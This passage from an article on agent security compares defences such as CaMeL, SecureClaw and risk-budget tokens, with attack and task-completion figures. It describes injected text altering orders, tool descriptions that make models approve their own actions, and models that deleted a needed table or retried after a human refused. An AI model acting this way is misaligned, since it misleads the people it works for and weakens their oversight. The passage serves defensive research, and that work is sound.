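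If the manager asks the agent to order the part named in a mechanic's email, the planning model never sees the email. Text planted in the email therefore can't add a step to the plan, such as sending the customer list to a stranger. It might still change the part number, since the agent has to take the number from the email. The policy then has to determine whether the agent may order a part named by that source.

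Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, let the model plan as it goes but take away its ability to act. The model proposes a request, and a policy engine approves that exact request, including the recipient and the version of any document. A separate executor, the only program that can reach the outside service, checks that the approval matches and that nobody has used it before. Sensitive data stays in a separate store, and the model gets a reference number and a short summary. Ma and Schmid compared the two designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, an older model:

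| Design | Successful attacks, of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 198 | 68 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. SecureClaw gave up nine tasks and let four attacks through. All four attacks used actions the policy allowed. Three involved the wrong person or missing context, and one changed the wrong object. The executor worked as designed each time, so preventing these attacks would have required a more specific policy, not tighter checks on approvals.

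Later measurements don't support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that CaMeL performs tasks about as well as an undefended agent. Of the ten defences that Ma, Li and colleagues tested, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of five models. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), agents that work through a computer's screen completed 22 of 86 tasks with a variant of CaMeL and 36 with a newer design called COBRA. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also found a substantial drop in task performance when each agent in a group ran CaMeL separately, and usually a smaller further drop when the protection covered the whole group.

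One likely reason is that a plan written in advance can't adapt to what the agent finds. The choice of policy also affects how many tasks agents complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies in the same enforcement software. Agents completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under a policy based on where data came from, but 33.2% under a stricter one that controlled how information could flow.

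### A valid token for a costly mistake

Even without an attacker, a model can propose something harmful that the rules allow. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) tested a system in which the model never holds the database password. A separate program estimates the loss an action could cause and compares it with the remaining risk budget. If the budget is large enough, the program issues a signed token for that exact action, and the database accepts changes only with such a token.

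Three models each did two database tasks five times. In one task, they had to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed. With a budget of 500 units, the system prevented the loss in all 30 runs across both tasks, although one had an API failure. With 6,500 units, enough to cover the deletion, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini each deleted the table in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two runs and didn't propose the deletion in the other three.

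Every deletion had a valid token. The budget limited how much the models could destroy, but the system could not detect that the table was still in use. Chen didn't measure how many tasks the agents completed, so the low-budget result is hard to judge, because a system that refused every change would also have prevented every loss.

### Human approval as another signature

Having the manager approve each action personally adds another signature, which can fail in the same ways as the first. Someone can steal the manager's key, deceive the manager or catch the manager in a hurry.

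The approval also has to come from the manager, not the model. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) lists "consent bypass" among the threats to AI agents: a malicious tool description leads the model to approve an action that should have required the user's consent. Muruaga similarly points out that a model can ignore prompts such as "always ask before deleting". A separate program should therefore collect the approval and show the manager the exact request, because an agent that has been fooled may also write a misleading summary.

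Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without considering them because there are so many. An attacker exploited it against Uber in 2022. The attacker had a contractor's password and kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one, and this genuine approval let the attacker in.

Studies of browser warnings suggest that the type and design of requests matter as well as their number. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a website's certificate, which are often false alarms, but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. Firefox users clicked through about a third of certificate warnings. These people were browsing for themselves, so the figures may not apply to a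 manager who approves an agent's work all day.

Agents can produce many approval requests. In another part of Chen's experiment, the system asked a person to approve deletions that exceeded the budget. The models often tried again after a refusal, and removing one table produced an average of 1.8 to 3.0 requests, depending on the model. The other task, cleaning up old rows, produced none because the system showed what the change would do instead of asking a person.

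Suppose the purchasing agent makes 200 requests a day and the manager needs 20 seconds to read each one properly. That takes 67 minutes a day, and the manager will probably start skimming. If only the ten most expensive requests need approval, reading them takes just over three minutes. The manager would then be more likely to read the request for the €380 bearing properly, but would miss a harmful request below the threshold.

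### Tracing who authorised what

Supporters of signed delegation can reply that signatures are still useful after something has gone wrong. South and colleagues treat auditability as a separate goal from authentication and authorisation. It lets all parties inspect credentials and check that nobody has altered them. If the workshop disputes the €380 order, the signed records can show that the manager issued the token, that the agent requested this bearing, and that the supplier shipped what the agent ordered.

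This evidence can narrow an investigation. If the agent's signature is missing, the supplier may have invented the order. If the signature is valid but the token had been revoked, the supplier's verifier probably failed. If both were valid, investigators can concentrate on why the agent chose that bearing.

The signatures don't contain the answer to that last question. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the path of authority from the path of information, and the signed tokens record the path of authority, from the manager to the agent. To find the planted text, the workshop also needs a record of the pages the agent read before it placed the order. The program that carries out the agent's requests should keep this record, because the agent's own account may repeat the false claim about safety rules.

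A record of human approval should include what the person saw. Otherwise, the log might show that the manager approved a €380 bearing when the screen showed only "replacement part, required for safety". The signature would then be poor evidence that the manager was to blame, even though it would be good evidence that the manager pressed the button.
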